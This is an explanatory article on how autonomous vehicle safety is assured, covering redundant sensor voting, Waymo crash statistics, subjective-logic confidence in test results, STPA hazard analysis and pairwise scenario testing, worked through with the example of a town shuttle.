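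The required driving distance grows without limit as the claimed rate *r* approaches the goal ε, whether or not a collision occurs. However, *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* proves that the extra distance needed after one fatality stays bounded.

So nearly all the saving depends on whether the team can defend its 90%. It might cite design reviews, simulation or the record of an earlier model, but there is no set rule for converting such evidence into a prior confidence. An assessor whose prior confidence is 80% will ask for twice the driving. The calculation is worthless if the team chose 90% to make the test feasible.

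### Three sensors and a vote

BMW took a different approach with its Personal Pilot L3, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 kilometres an hour and lets the driver look away from the road. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the method behind its release. They wanted to avoid what they call the "approval trap", in which a company builds a vehicle and then finds that it would need a substantial fleet and many years to prove it safe by driving. The method is to design a system with redundant parts, test the parts, and calculate the failure rate of the whole.

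They illustrate this with a vehicle that brakes for a pedestrian if at least two of its three sensors detect one. A mistake by one sensor alone therefore can't make the vehicle miss a pedestrian or brake for nothing. In the example, engineers collect 1,000 representative encounters with pedestrians, in which the camera misses no one, the lidar (a laser scanner) misses one person and the radar misses two.

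After *k* misses in *m* encounters, the expected probability of a miss is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 2), if the engineers initially considered all values equally likely. This gives 1/1,002, 2/1,002 and 3/1,002 for the three sensors. The vote fails if two or more miss the same person, and when misses are independent the probability of this is

p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

The engineers would need about 100,000 stops without a miss to reach the same estimate by testing the complete vehicle. Testing the sensors separately reduces the data needed by a factor of 100.

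This figure is an expected value, not an upper bound. A team testing the complete vehicle would need about 270,000 stops without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the vote fails at most 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Werling and colleagues warn that they chose their numbers for clarity and sacrificed some realism.

The saving comes almost entirely from assuming that the sensors fail independently. Werling and colleagues assume this for a first analysis because the sensors work on different physical principles, and their framework includes a later step for dependent performance. A small amount of dependence cancels most of the benefit. Suppose each sensor misses one pedestrian in 10,000. If the misses are independent, two or more sensors miss the same person about 3 times in 100 million encounters (3 × 10⁻⁸). But if 1% of the misses have a cause that affects all three sensors, such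 as a child hidden behind a parked van until the last moment, these shared misses alone occur once in a million encounters (10⁻⁶), which makes the vote more than 30 times as likely to fail.

The sensor tests would almost certainly not reveal this. About 30,000 encounters without a miss show, at 95% confidence, that a sensor's miss rate is no worse than one in 10,000. Those encounters have only about a 3% chance of including a shared miss. To rule out shared misses at a rate of one in a million, the team would need to record all the sensors together over three million encounters.

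Gottschalk and colleagues derive the same limit for two redundant neural networks, where the system fails only if both are wrong. If each network fails with probability *p* and their failures have correlation ρ, the probability that both fail is approximately ρ*p* + *p*². Even when ρ is only 0.01, redundancy can lower the failure rate by a factor of at most about 100. For the full benefit, ρ has to be about as small as *p*, and they show that proving this takes roughly as much data as testing the complete system would.

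They also measured the correlation in small networks that classified handwritten letters and simple photographs. When both networks had the same training data, the correlation between their errors was between 0.71 and 0.74. Separate training data lowered it to between 0.57 and 0.66, while a different architecture made hardly any difference. Special training could reduce the average correlation to zero, but it made the networks less accurate.

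These were toy problems, and Gottschalk and colleagues say the results do not carry over directly to sensors as different as cameras, lidar and radar. Their experiments with different views of the same three-dimensional digit reduced the correlation more effectively, but not enough to achieve the theoretical savings. The results are the strongest evidence against a cheaper plan, in which the team runs three networks on images from one camera and treats them as independent. At a correlation of 0.6, a second network lowers the failure rate by only about 40%.

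### Day and night

Every calculation so far has assumed that the test drives resemble service. Suppose the shuttle misses one pedestrian in 100,000 by day and one in 1,000 by night, and that 10% of the encounters in its tests take place at night. Its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.1 × 10⁻³ = 1.09 × 10⁻⁴

Then the town extends the timetable for people coming home from restaurants, and 40% of encounters now take place at night:

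0.6 × 10⁻⁵ + 0.4 × 10⁻³ = 4.06 × 10⁻⁴

The shuttle now misses almost four times as many pedestrians per encounter, although nobody has changed a line of its software.

A margin of error does not account for this change. With a million test encounters under the old timetable, the team would expect about 109 misses, and a 95% interval would run from roughly 0.9 to 1.3 misses per 10,000 encounters. The new rate is about 4 per 10,000. More testing under the old timetable would narrow the interval and leave the new rate further outside it.

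A test set with equal numbers of day and night encounters would give 5.05 × 10⁻⁴, which is wrong for both timetables. Burton and Herd warn about this simple share of failures. An unscrupulous team could also choose a mix that lowers the estimate. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* points out that a developer can easily accumulate "low value" miles on empty roads.

The remedy is to measure the failure rates by day and by night separately, then weight them by the mix expected in service. If the timetable changes, the team can recalculate the combined rate without testing again. Betschinske and colleagues describe a related method from ISO 21448, which splits the rate of a hazardous behaviour into how often its triggering condition occurs and how likely the system is to fail when it does. A team can estimate each factor using whichever method costs least. If it has an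 upper bound on each factor with 97.5% confidence, the product of the two bounds is an upper bound on the overall rate with at least 95% confidence.

Both methods need the frequencies. The team can get the share of night encounters from a timetable and pedestrian counts, but it has no similar source for the frequency of fire hoses. Mislabelled images can also distort a measured rate, as can unrecorded differences between test and service conditions.

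### What Waymo's crash record establishes

For many years nobody could apply these formulas to a real driverless fleet, because no fleet had driven far enough. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, now reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026 in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. It compares its crashes with police records for human drivers in the same areas, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most.

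Waymo reports 0.67 crashes with an injury per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, it reports 0.01 per million miles, 95% below the benchmark of 0.21. Waymo plots 95% intervals for these comparisons. The published rates correspond to about 182 injury crashes, which gives a 95% Poisson interval of 0.58 to 0.78 per million miles. If the benchmark is exact, the reduction is between 79% and 85%. The serious category contains only about three crashes, so its interval is much wider in relative terms, from 0.002 to 0.032 per million miles, but the upper end is still 85% below the benchmark.

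Results for individual cities need more care. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta because it had none there. For each city, the zero-failure formula gives the highest serious-crash rate compatible with the record at 95% confidence.

| City | Miles without a serious crash | Highest compatible rate (per million miles) | Human benchmark (per million miles) |
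|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

Waymo's record in Los Angeles supports a reduction of at least 70%. In Austin, its record barely shows that it does better than human drivers. In Atlanta, Waymo would need about five million more miles without a serious crash to show this. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* reports that the company also hasn't driven enough miles to assess fatal crashes separately.

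These intervals don't account for errors in the benchmark. Waymo raises the human injury rate because drivers fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes nationally to the police, and it acknowledges that this share may vary between cities. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.6 per million miles and the reduction about 74%. The comparison also excludes freeways, and these cities get hardly any snow. Crash rates are generally higher late at night, but Waymo explains that it can't adjust for time of day because the human mileage data come only as annual averages. If its cars do a larger share of their driving at night than human drivers do, the comparison understates their advantage, and if they do a smaller share, it overstates it.

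IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) presents an independent study of an earlier period by a research institute that American insurers fund. From 2021 to 2024, Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles without a driver and had 64 crashes that a person would typically have reported to the police. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. A Poisson interval around the 64 crashes puts the reduction between about 60% and 76%.

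Here the researchers' judgement matters more than the sampling error, because they had to decide which crashes a reasonable person would have reported. Across all companies, they kept 22% of the 736 crashes. But Waymo's driverless crash rate would match the human rate only if they had wrongly discarded about 139 of its crashes, more than twice as many as they kept. The result is again weakest in Austin, where the crash rate was 4% above the human one in a small sample.

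Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) reports a different objection, about the choice of benchmark. Some critics argue that comparing new cars full of expensive sensors with a human-driven fleet that includes old cars and distracted drivers mainly demonstrates the value of automatic emergency braking. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are, and that nobody has good mileage figures for sober, attentive drivers alone. That is a fair answer for a city that wants to know whether robotaxis have reduced injuries, but a regulator who wants to know whether the driving software is better than a careful person in an equally modern car will need a different comparison.

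Waymo uses its safety case to decide whether a new version of its software is safe enough to release, and uses the crash record only afterwards, to check whether the process worked. The 271.3 million miles also accumulated over several years and a series of software versions, and how much can be inferred from them about the next version is a separate question. The shuttle team can't use them as evidence for its own vehicle at all, since that vehicle has different sensors and software and runs in a different town.

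## How far should doubts about the evidence lower a measured result?

Suppose the shuttle team buys a test set of labelled street images and runs its pedestrian detector on them. The detector finds 39,800 of the 40,000 pedestrians in the images, so its *recall*, the share of pedestrians it finds, is 99.5%, with a 95% interval from 99.4% to 99.6%. The team's target is 98%, so the detector appears to meet it easily.

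The interval covers only sampling error, as with the shuttle's day and night drives. It would be just as narrow if the supplier had filmed only on dry summer afternoons.

A team member checks 1,000 of the labels by hand and finds three wrong. The team also asks the supplier how well the images represent the shuttle's route, and the supplier answers "99.5%". Both are reasons to trust the measured recall a little less, and the team has to decide how much less.

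### Dow's four levels

Burton and Herd sort such doubts using a hierarchy by the economist Sheila Dow (2012), of which they adopt the first four levels.

| Level | What is uncertain | The shuttle team's version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outcomes, because the world is partly random | The detector finds one pedestrian and misses another in much the same position |
| 2 | The estimate, given the evidence | Is recall nearer 99.4% or 99.6%? |
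| 3 | Whether the evidence is complete and valid | Are the labels right, and do the images resemble the route? |
| 4 | The structure that produces the outcomes | Does anyone know which features of a street make the detector fail? |

Dow holds that people can measure a probability only if they know all the possible outcomes and the structure that generates them. The interval at level 2 therefore depends on knowledge at levels 3 and 4, which people can doubt in turn. In theory, the doubts could continue without end. Burton and Herd use a borrowed term, "uncertainty escalator", for this problem.

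They combine the levels with grades of severity from Bradley and Drechsler (2014). *Certainty* is full knowledge of the real system. Under *mild* uncertainty, people have enough information for a precise judgement, such as a correct probability. Under *severe* uncertainty they can make only a partial or imprecise judgement, and under *ignorance* none at all. On this account, a safety argument deserves high confidence if its assertions carry only mild uncertainty at all four levels. The shuttle's test result meets that condition at level 2, but its narrow interval is not evidence about level 3.

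Safety analysis relies more on judgement as the level of uncertainty rises. At levels 1 and 2, a variance or a confidence interval is enough. At level 3, the team can still use numbers but must estimate some of them by judgement, for which Dow suggests subjective probabilities or evidence theory. Burton and Herd consider reliable quantitative statements impossible at level 4. The team can at most rank competing accounts of the system by how much it trusts them. Burton and Herd treat severe uncertainty or ignorance at this level as a form of ontological uncertainty.

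Burton and Herd assess pedestrian detection, where engineers can describe only in words who counts as a pedestrian, where pedestrians may appear and how they may behave. They rate this uncertainty as severe, and possibly as ignorance at level 4. They suggest changing the task rather than applying a statistical remedy. For example, engineers could require the system to detect every obstacle, human or not, or restrict the operational design domain (ODD).

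### Opinions with an uncommitted part

The doubts about labels and representativeness are at level 3. One way to put numbers on them is *subjective logic*, a method of calculating with uncertain beliefs that the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed. *A Logic for Uncertain Probabilities* uses the word *opinion* for the representation of one person's belief. The same two researchers who applied Dow's levels later applied subjective logic to test results: Herd and Burton (2024), in *Can you trust your ML metrics?*, express an opinion about a true-or-false claim in four numbers:

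- **Belief (*b*)** is the weight in favour of the claim.
- **Disbelief (*d*)** is the weight against it.
- **Uncertainty (*u*)** is the weight that the person does not commit either way.
- **The base rate (*a*)** is the probability the person would give the claim without any evidence, often 0.5.

The first three add up to 1. The expected probability of the claim is *b* + *au*, so the base rate is the fraction of the uncommitted part that counts toward the claim.

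If a test produces *r* successes and *s* failures, the opinion is

b = r / (r + s + W),  d = s / (r + s + W),  u = W / (r + s + W)

*W* is usually 2, which amounts to adding two imaginary observations to the real ones. With no real observations, *u* is 1, and it shrinks as they accumulate.

Each such opinion corresponds to a *beta distribution*, a curve that gives the relative plausibility of every possible success rate from 0 to 1. Its parameters are α = *r* + *aW* and β = *s* + (1 − *a*)*W*. The team can read a 95% interval from the curve, which is tall and narrow when the sample is large. The conversion also works in reverse, so an opinion that somebody stated without counting anything is equivalent to *bW*/*u* successes and *dW*/*u* failures.

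Herd and Burton use *trust discounting* to adjust a test result for doubts about what the test depends on, such as the labels. The team multiplies the belief and disbelief from the test by its belief in that dependency, and assigns the remaining weight to uncertainty. A wrong label therefore counts as a case from which the team has learned nothing, rather than as a missed pedestrian.

### From 99.5% to 98.76%

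The test gives an opinion with belief, disbelief and uncertainty of (39,800/40,002, 200/40,002, 2/40,002), or about (0.9950, 0.0050, 0.00005). The label check gives (997/1,002, 3/1,002, 2/1,002), or about (0.9950, 0.0030, 0.0020). Discounting the first opinion by the second lowers the belief to 0.9950 × 0.9950 = 0.9900, leaves the disbelief at about 0.0050, and raises the uncertainty from 0.00005 to 0.0050.

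The supplier has provided no counts. The team could enter its 99.5% as a belief of 0.99, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 0.01, because with a base rate of 0.5 these give an expected value of 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.995. The team then applies discounting again.

| Evidence included | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected recall | Lower end of 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | 0.9950 | 0.0050 | 0.00005 | 99.50% | 99.4% |
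| Test result and label check | 0.9900 | 0.0050 | 0.0050 | 99.25% | 98.2% |
| Test result, label check and supplier's figure | 0.9801 | 0.0049 | 0.0150 | 98.76% | 96.3% |

Expected recall is still above the 98% target, but the lower end of the interval is now well below it. If the safety case has to show 98% recall with 95% confidence, the team can't make the claim.

Enlarging the test set from 40,000 pedestrians to four million would still leave the lower end at about 96.3%, because the size of the test contributes almost nothing to the final uncertainty. Two thirds of that uncertainty comes from the supplier's remark.

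The result also depends on the choice of base rate. With a base rate of 0.5, the uncommitted 1.5% counts as if the detector would find only half of those pedestrians, which is a harsh assumption about a detector that found 99.5% of the people in its test. With a base rate of 0.995, expected recall would stay at 99.5% despite both doubts, although the lower end of the interval would still fall to about 97.8%. The drop to 98.76% therefore comes largely from the base rate, while the widening of the interval depends less on it.

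For the labels, the team can do better than discounting. If 0.3% of the labels are wrong, 120 of the 40,000 are affected. In the worst case each of them conceals a miss, which would make 320 misses and a recall of 99.2%. The label check was small, so the true error rate could be as high as about 0.9%, but even then the worst case is roughly 550 misses and a recall of 98.6%. Discounting put the lower end at 98.2%, which is more pessimistic than the worst case. (Neither figure covers pedestrians whom the labellers overlooked altogether, because they are not among the 40,000.)

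A team should work out how each doubt would change the count where it can, and use discounting for the doubts where it can't. Representativeness is one of the doubts that need discounting, because the test set puts no bound on how much worse the detector might perform on streets the supplier never filmed.

### Construction signs

Herd and Burton tried the method on a neural network that recognises traffic signs. They focused on construction signs, because a self-driving car on a motorway has to hand control back to the driver before roadworks. The network recognised 470 of the 480 construction signs in the test data, a recall of 98%.

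Allowing for the small sample gave a lower limit of 95.6% on the network's recall. A further discount for *calibration*, how well the network's stated confidence matches how often it is right, reduced the limit to 94%. The paper recommends assuming a recall of at most 94% for safety purposes. It describes both limits as the lower ends of 95% intervals, but the figures match 99% intervals. At 95%, the limits would be about 96.2% and 94.8%, so the correction is somewhat smaller than it appears.

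Doubt about how well the data covered the conditions in the ODD had a much larger effect. Herd and Burton had no measurement of this coverage, so they tried a range of values. The lower limit was 91% at 99% coverage and 70% at 90% coverage.

They also describe a way to measure coverage. Their example of an ODD lists seven features, including time of day, road condition, rain and fog, each with a few possible values. These make 960 combinations, and coverage is the share that appears in the data. A supplier with images of 955 combinations could report 99.5% coverage. This figure would have a clear meaning, but it would count common and rare combinations equally and would not account for features missing from the list, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge.

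### Dempster-Shafer theory and Bayesian networks

Subjective logic grew partly out of *Dempster-Shafer theory*, an older belief theory that also lets people leave part of their belief uncommitted. *Uncertainty Characteristics of Subjective Opinions* (Jøsang, Cho and Chen, 2018) describes opinions as extending that theory's belief functions to include base rates. In 2013, Ayoub and colleagues proposed a Dempster-Shafer method for safety arguments. As Herd and Burton describe it, assessors score both how sufficient and how insufficient each part of an argument is, because people who look only for support tend to find it.

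The theory's rule for combining evidence can produce strange results when sources disagree. Suppose two engineers investigate why the shuttle braked on an empty road. One is 99% sure that the cause was glare and gives a software bug 1%. The other is 99% sure that it was a plastic bag and also gives a bug 1%. If only one cause can be right, the rule discards every combination in which the engineers disagree. Only the bug remains, so the rule assigns it a belief of 100%, even though both engineers considered it very unlikely.

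According to Herd and Burton, Jøsang argues that the rule works correctly for a narrower purpose, combining constraints on belief, and that people have misapplied it. Subjective logic has several combination operators for different situations, so an analyst who picks the right one avoids this problem.

A *Bayesian network* represents doubts as linked variables, with probabilities for how each depends on others. Denney and colleagues used one in 2011 to calculate confidence in a safety argument. They gave each source of uncertainty five possible states, from very low to very high confidence, and mapped each state to a range of numbers. Such a network can represent doubts with a common cause, such as a supplier who rushed and so both mislabelled images and skipped the difficult streets. Trust discounting multiplies the two doubts as if they were independent. But a Bayesian network needs more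 probabilities than the other methods, and Denney and colleagues warn that these are hard to choose from subjective judgement alone.

### The dispute over calculated confidence

All these methods can turn a weak argument into an exact-looking percentage. Their developers have to answer the criticism in Graydon and Holloway's 2017 investigation of proposed techniques for quantifying confidence in assurance arguments. *A deductive approach to safety assurance* (Herd, Zacchi and Burton, 2024) cites that investigation for the warning that no formalism can by itself guarantee the confidence it computes. The paper accepts the warning and adds that users need to understand how their choice of evidence affects the result.

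Their own example shows how difficult that is. It concerns construction signs again, and has three inputs:

- An expert judges it "very likely true with high confidence" that the camera works normally and the weather is within specification. A mapping from words to numbers turns this into the opinion (0.874, 0.051, 0.075), with an expected value of 91%.
- If these assumptions hold, the network recognises the signs with an expected probability of 97.9%.
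- Nobody knows whether the system stays safe when the assumptions fail, so that opinion is (0, 0, 1), complete uncertainty.

The top-level claim has an expected value of 98%, which is surprisingly high, and a lower limit of 89.6%. If the assumptions hold 91% of the time, and the system has a 50% chance of coping when they don't, ordinary probability gives 0.911 × 0.979 + 0.089 × 0.5, or 93.6%. The published 98% implies a base rate of about 0.98 for the top-level claim, whereas the inputs started from 0.5. In effect, the calculation assumes that the network performs about as well in bad conditions, where its performance is unknown, as it does in good ones.

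The lower limit does reflect the missing knowledge, since it falls below the 96.4% obtained from the test result alone. An assessor who reads only the expected value will conclude that total ignorance about a broken camera has no effect on the result. A safety case that uses such a method should therefore report the lower limit, the base rates and the result under other plausible base rates.

Herd and colleagues reply to Graydon and Holloway that analysts should identify the doubts about their evidence and build them into the argument. That makes the doubts visible, but someone still has to decide how large they are. Herd and Burton concede that further empirical work is needed to establish how well their distributions capture the real statistical uncertainty. A convincing test would compare intervals calculated this way with the recall that many systems later achieve in service.

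Researchers have since extended the method without removing the need for judgement. *Assessing Trustworthiness of AI Training Dataset using Subjective Logic* (Ouattara, Krontiris and colleagues, 2025) addresses properties such as bias, which emerge only in a dataset as a whole. Representativeness is another such property, so the shuttle team can check labels one at a time but can assess representativeness only across the whole dataset.

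*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) starts from a detector that found 2,334 cones and missed 106, a recall of 95.66%. The resulting opinion has an uncertainty of only 0.0008, so the paper adds more uncertainty to allow for limited knowledge of the dataset's quality. The count of cones can't determine how much to add. *CUBICS* (2026) estimates how well machine-learning components perform in a given situation, which would suit a shuttle that detects people less reliably at night.

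### When an expert supplies the number

Methods such as belief theory further blur the border between statistical and scenario uncertainty, because they can turn an expert's verbal judgement into a number with three decimal places. If every such number counted as statistical, a team could reclassify any scenario uncertainty as statistical by asking someone for a guess.

Subjective logic can prevent this by separating a guess from the evidence for it. The fire officer guessed that a hose would lie across the route on one day in 200. If the officer has no evidence for that figure, the team can enter it as a base rate of 0.005, with a belief of 0, a disbelief of 0 and an uncertainty of 1. The expected probability is then 0.5%, and the uncertainty of 1 shows that no evidence supports it. If someone had instead checked 200 days of records and found a hose on one of them, the figure would have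 statistical support and the uncertainty would be about 0.01.

The same conversion shows how much the team assumed when it accepted the supplier's 99.5%. A belief of 0.99 with an uncertainty of 0.01 is equivalent to 198 successes and no failures, so the team credited the supplier with passing 198 independent checks of representativeness. The team should ask to see those checks, or evidence of similar weight.

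A supplier who calls a dataset "99.5% representative" has to say what the percentage measures before anyone can check it. It could be the share of ODD combinations in the data, the share of streets on the route that the images cover, or only the supplier's confidence that the dataset is representative. If it is the supplier's confidence, the supplier's record matters. A supplier who has given 20 earlier datasets the same figure should be able to show how detectors tested on them performed in use.

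A good record helps only if the new case resembles the old ones. If the earlier datasets came from motorways and the shuttle runs through a market town, the supplier may not know which features of the town affect the detector. This is a doubt at Dow's fourth level, and neither 0.99 nor any other degree of belief would be justified. The team would do better to film its own route and test the detector on that footage, or to leave the supplier's data out of the claim.

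## What can scenarios show when nobody knows the probabilities?

The shuttle team cannot justify an estimate of how often a fire hose will lie across the shuttle's route. But if the shuttle stops for a hose every time on a test track, the team has evidence about its safety that doesn't depend on how often hoses appear.

A claim built on such tests has this form:

For every situation on the list, the shuttle stays safe or comes to a safe stop.

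Unlike Burton and Herd's inequality, this claim doesn't weight the inputs, so good results on common inputs can't make up for bad results on rare ones, and a single failure refutes the claim. But it holds only for the situations on the list and doesn't give a failure rate. A team that has established it for 200 situations still can't say how many people the shuttle is likely to injure next year.

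Leaving out the weights can also reveal failures that an average hides. Hunter, McDermid and Burton warn in *Safety Analysis of Autonomous Railway Systems* (2024) that purely statistical measures can overlook rare situations in which a system always does badly. The shuttle's detector missed 200 of the 40,000 pedestrians in the purchased images. If those 200 were the only people holding umbrellas, the detector missed everyone with an umbrella, and a team with "umbrella" on its list would find this out in an afternoon.

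"Safe stop" also needs a definition for each situation, because a shuttle that stops just short of a fire hose may block the next fire engine.

### Finding the situations

Hazard analysis derives the list of scenarios from a model of the system instead of relying on what engineers happen to remember. One widely used method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), treats accidents as failures of control rather than as chains of component failures.

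In the *STPA Handbook*, Leveson and Thomas (2018) argue that analysts can assign a probability to a chain of failures only if the failures are random, and that software and people do not satisfy this assumption. They define a hazard as a system state that will lead to a loss in some worst-case environment. A release of toxic gas from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard even if the wind would usually carry the gas away from the town, and analysts don't need to know how often it does.

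For the shuttle, the four steps of STPA might go as follows:

1. **Define losses and hazards.** The loss is injury to a person. The hazard is that the shuttle fails to keep a safe distance from someone.
2. **Model the control structure.** The driving computer commands the brakes, and the cameras give it feedback about the street.
3. **Identify unsafe control actions.** For each command, the team considers what happens if the computer omits it, gives it when it shouldn't, gives it too early or too late, or stops or continues it at the wrong moment. One result is that the computer does not command braking when a pedestrian is in the shuttle's path.
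4. **Identify loss scenarios.** The team works out how each unsafe control action could come about, and how a correct command could fail to take effect.

Building scenarios, which is Step 4 of STPA, used to depend heavily on who took part. In *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) divides the scenarios into four classes according to where in the control loop things go wrong.

| Where control breaks down | A scenario for the shuttle |
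|---|---|
| Controller | The computer receives a correct report of a pedestrian but expects her to step back, so it doesn't brake |
| Feedback | A pedestrian is in the path, but low sun keeps the camera from detecting her |
| Control path | The computer commands braking, but the command never reaches the brakes |
| Controlled process | The brakes receive the command, but the shuttle slides on wet leaves |

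A reviewer can check a list against these classes. If every entry concerns the camera, the team has skipped three quarters of the loop.

Thomas illustrates the approach with the crash of the Mars Polar Lander. The lander's legs vibrated as they unfolded, which caused sensors in the footpads to signal a touchdown. The computer shut down the descent engines about 40 metres up, and the lander hit the ground at about 80 kilometres an hour. Every part had worked as specified, but the software lacked a requirement to keep the engines running until the lander was on the ground. According to Thomas, a safety assessment based on component failures had overlooked this.

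Using STPA, the team can identify that the camera might miss a pedestrian, but they still have to work out when. *Triggering-condition analysis* starts from the known weaknesses of a sensor or network and looks for conditions that would expose them. If strong light saturates the shuttle's camera, the team can look along the route for places where the shuttle faces the evening sun, or where a wet road reflects the headlights of a bus. *A Systematic Literature Review on Safety of the Intended Functionality* (2025) describes work on lane-keeping assistance in which engineers used STPA to find hazardous control actions, then evaluated the system's insufficiencies under various triggering conditions.

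Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison STPA found all the causes that older methods found, and many more. Thomas reports that in every application so far, the four classes have turned up critical scenarios that earlier work had missed. Both claims come from people who developed the method. If each new analysis finds something the previous one missed, the newest list of scenarios is probably incomplete too. Burton and McDermid explain that this is hard to avoid because an analysis can only reveal failures that its model of the system and the environment can represent.

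### A train that existed only on paper

Hunter and colleagues developed a method called SACRED for a proposed driverless light-rail system in Berlin that would use front-mounted cameras to detect obstacles. Because the system was hypothetical, there was little to test and no service record, so scenarios were almost the only evidence available.

SACRED has seven steps. Analysts turn the idea for the system into a model of where it will operate (1), then identify hazards from that model and from earlier systems (2). They label each hazard *physical* if it concerns the effect in the real world or *digital* if it concerns how a computer represents it. They check the hazards with people who do the job today, for example by interviewing train drivers, and read old incident reports to find out what prevents accidents (3).

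The analysts then reassess how critical each hazard is (4). If the interviews reveal a new source of hazards, they update the model and repeat steps 2 and 3. After that, they plan responses to the critical hazards, including what happens if the system fails to detect one (5), compare the design with existing technology (6), and write down the conditions under which the train can run safely (7).

The feedback from drivers is probably the most useful part of the method for the shuttle team. A bus driver with fifteen years on the route may know that children cut across the road behind the bakery, which no model of the shuttle's control loop would contain. But the 2024 paper leaves the sub-steps and the physical–digital split to later work. It also reports no trial, so there is no evidence yet of how many hazards SACRED finds or misses.

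### From a sentence to a test

"A hose lies across the road" is too vague to test. Engineers make it precise in stages. An *abstract scenario* describes the objects and how they relate, such as a hose that crosses the shuttle's lane. A *logical scenario* gives each parameter a range: the hose is 4 to 11 centimetres thick, it lies at 30 to 90 degrees to the lane, and the shuttle approaches at 5 to 20 kilometres an hour. Only a *concrete scenario*, which fixes every value, can be run on a track or in a simulator.

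*Assessing the Quality of Concrete Scenarios Generated from Scenario Classes* (2026) points out that abstract and logical scenarios are both classes, each usually containing infinitely many concrete scenarios. The claim that the shuttle is safe "for every situation on the list" therefore generalises from a finite number of tests to infinitely many possible hoses. This is reasonable if the shuttle's behaviour changes smoothly between the tested values, but a neural network does not guarantee that it will.

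Tests at the edges of the ranges help. *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) builds a small test set by starting with the boundaries of each range and then adding combinations of the influential factors. If the shuttle's specification requires it to stop for obstacles more than ten centimetres high, testing with hoses just under and just over ten centimetres is more informative than testing with hoses of six and seven centimetres.

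Some concrete scenarios are impossible to pass. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van two metres ahead of a shuttle travelling at 20 kilometres an hour. With a reaction time of 0.3 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 4.8 metres to stop. The team would learn nothing about the detector from this test, and *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) accordingly requires critical tests to be ones the vehicle could in principle handle. The scenario must still stay in the safety case. At 10 kilometres an hour the shuttle stops within about 1.6 metres, so the team can deal with the scenario by lowering the speed limit beside parked vans.

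### Sixteen tests out of 1,024

Suppose the team describes encounters with people in the road using five factors, each with four values:

- **Light:** day, low sun, dusk, night
- **Weather:** dry, drizzle, heavy rain, fog
- **Person:** adult, child, cyclist, wheelchair user
- **Position:** from the left, from the right, straight ahead, from behind a van
- **Shuttle speed:** 5, 10, 15 or 20 kilometres an hour

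Five factors with four values each give 4⁵ = 1,024 combinations, too many for a test track. *Pairwise testing* requires only that every pair of values from two different factors occurs in at least one test. The five factors form ten pairs of factors, each with 16 pairs of values, so the tests must cover 160 pairs of values. One test covers ten of these, so 16 tests are just enough if no pair of values occurs twice, which is possible for these numbers. Tools such as ACTS and PICT, both listed in *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), can generate such test sets.

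Covering larger combinations takes more tests:

| Every combination of values for | Fewest tests | Share of the 1,024 |
|---|---|---|
| any one factor | 4 | 0.4% |
| any two factors | 16 | 1.6% |
| any three factors | 64 | 6.3% |
| any four factors | 256 | 25% |
| all five factors | 1,024 | 100% |

Suppose the shuttle fails only when it meets a child in heavy rain at night. There are 64 combinations of light, weather and person, and the 16 tests cover 16 of them, so there is a one in four chance that the team tested this one. The team may well have tested a child in heavy rain by day, a child on a dry night and an adult in heavy rain at night, and the shuttle may have passed each time.

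Pairwise testing can miss other failures too. The shuttle might fail at 12 kilometres an hour but not at 10 or 15. It might fail to detect dark coats, which aren't among the factors. Or it might fail on a particular pair only half the time. Since each pair occurs in just one test, the team would then have an even chance of seeing a pass.

A coverage figure means little without the name of the measure. With five factors of four values each, four tests can include every value, which gives 100% single-factor coverage. They include only 40 of the 160 pairs of values, or 25%, and 0.4% of the full combinations. *WM-Cov* (2026) combines single-factor and pairwise coverage in a weighted sum, because driving failures often arise from interactions between context and behaviour. With equal weights for the two parts, and for each factor and pair within them, the four tests would score 62.5%.

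None of these figures accounts for factors missing from the list. *Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) calculates an index from five parameters (two speeds, an angle, a distance and a time) and treats a value near 1 as a sign of completeness, although the parameters do not include low sun or dark coats.

### Trusting the list and the simulator

The team could run all 1,024 combinations in a simulator and only the 16 pairwise tests on the track. It would then also need to argue in its safety case that the list is complete enough and that the simulator is credible.

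Practitioners have no agreed way to argue that a collection of scenarios is complete. For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop or test automated driving at nine companies in six countries. The interviewees described many ways to extend a collection, such as adding road data or generating new situations with AI, but none reported an established method for deciding when coverage or realism is sufficient. Some relied partly on engineering experience, and time and money also limited how much they tested. The sample is small, and the researchers recruited seven of the nine through existing contacts. But published research seems no further ahead. *From Research to Practice* (2026), a review of research on testing automated driving, included only one study on the completeness of testing for end-to-end systems, and that study's approach doesn't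 guarantee completeness.

A team can document its search by recording which methods it used, who took part, which control loops they examined and how many new situations the last few rounds produced. An assessor can then raise specific objections, for example that the team never spoke to a bus driver. Estimating how much the search has missed is a separate problem, which belongs to ontological uncertainty.

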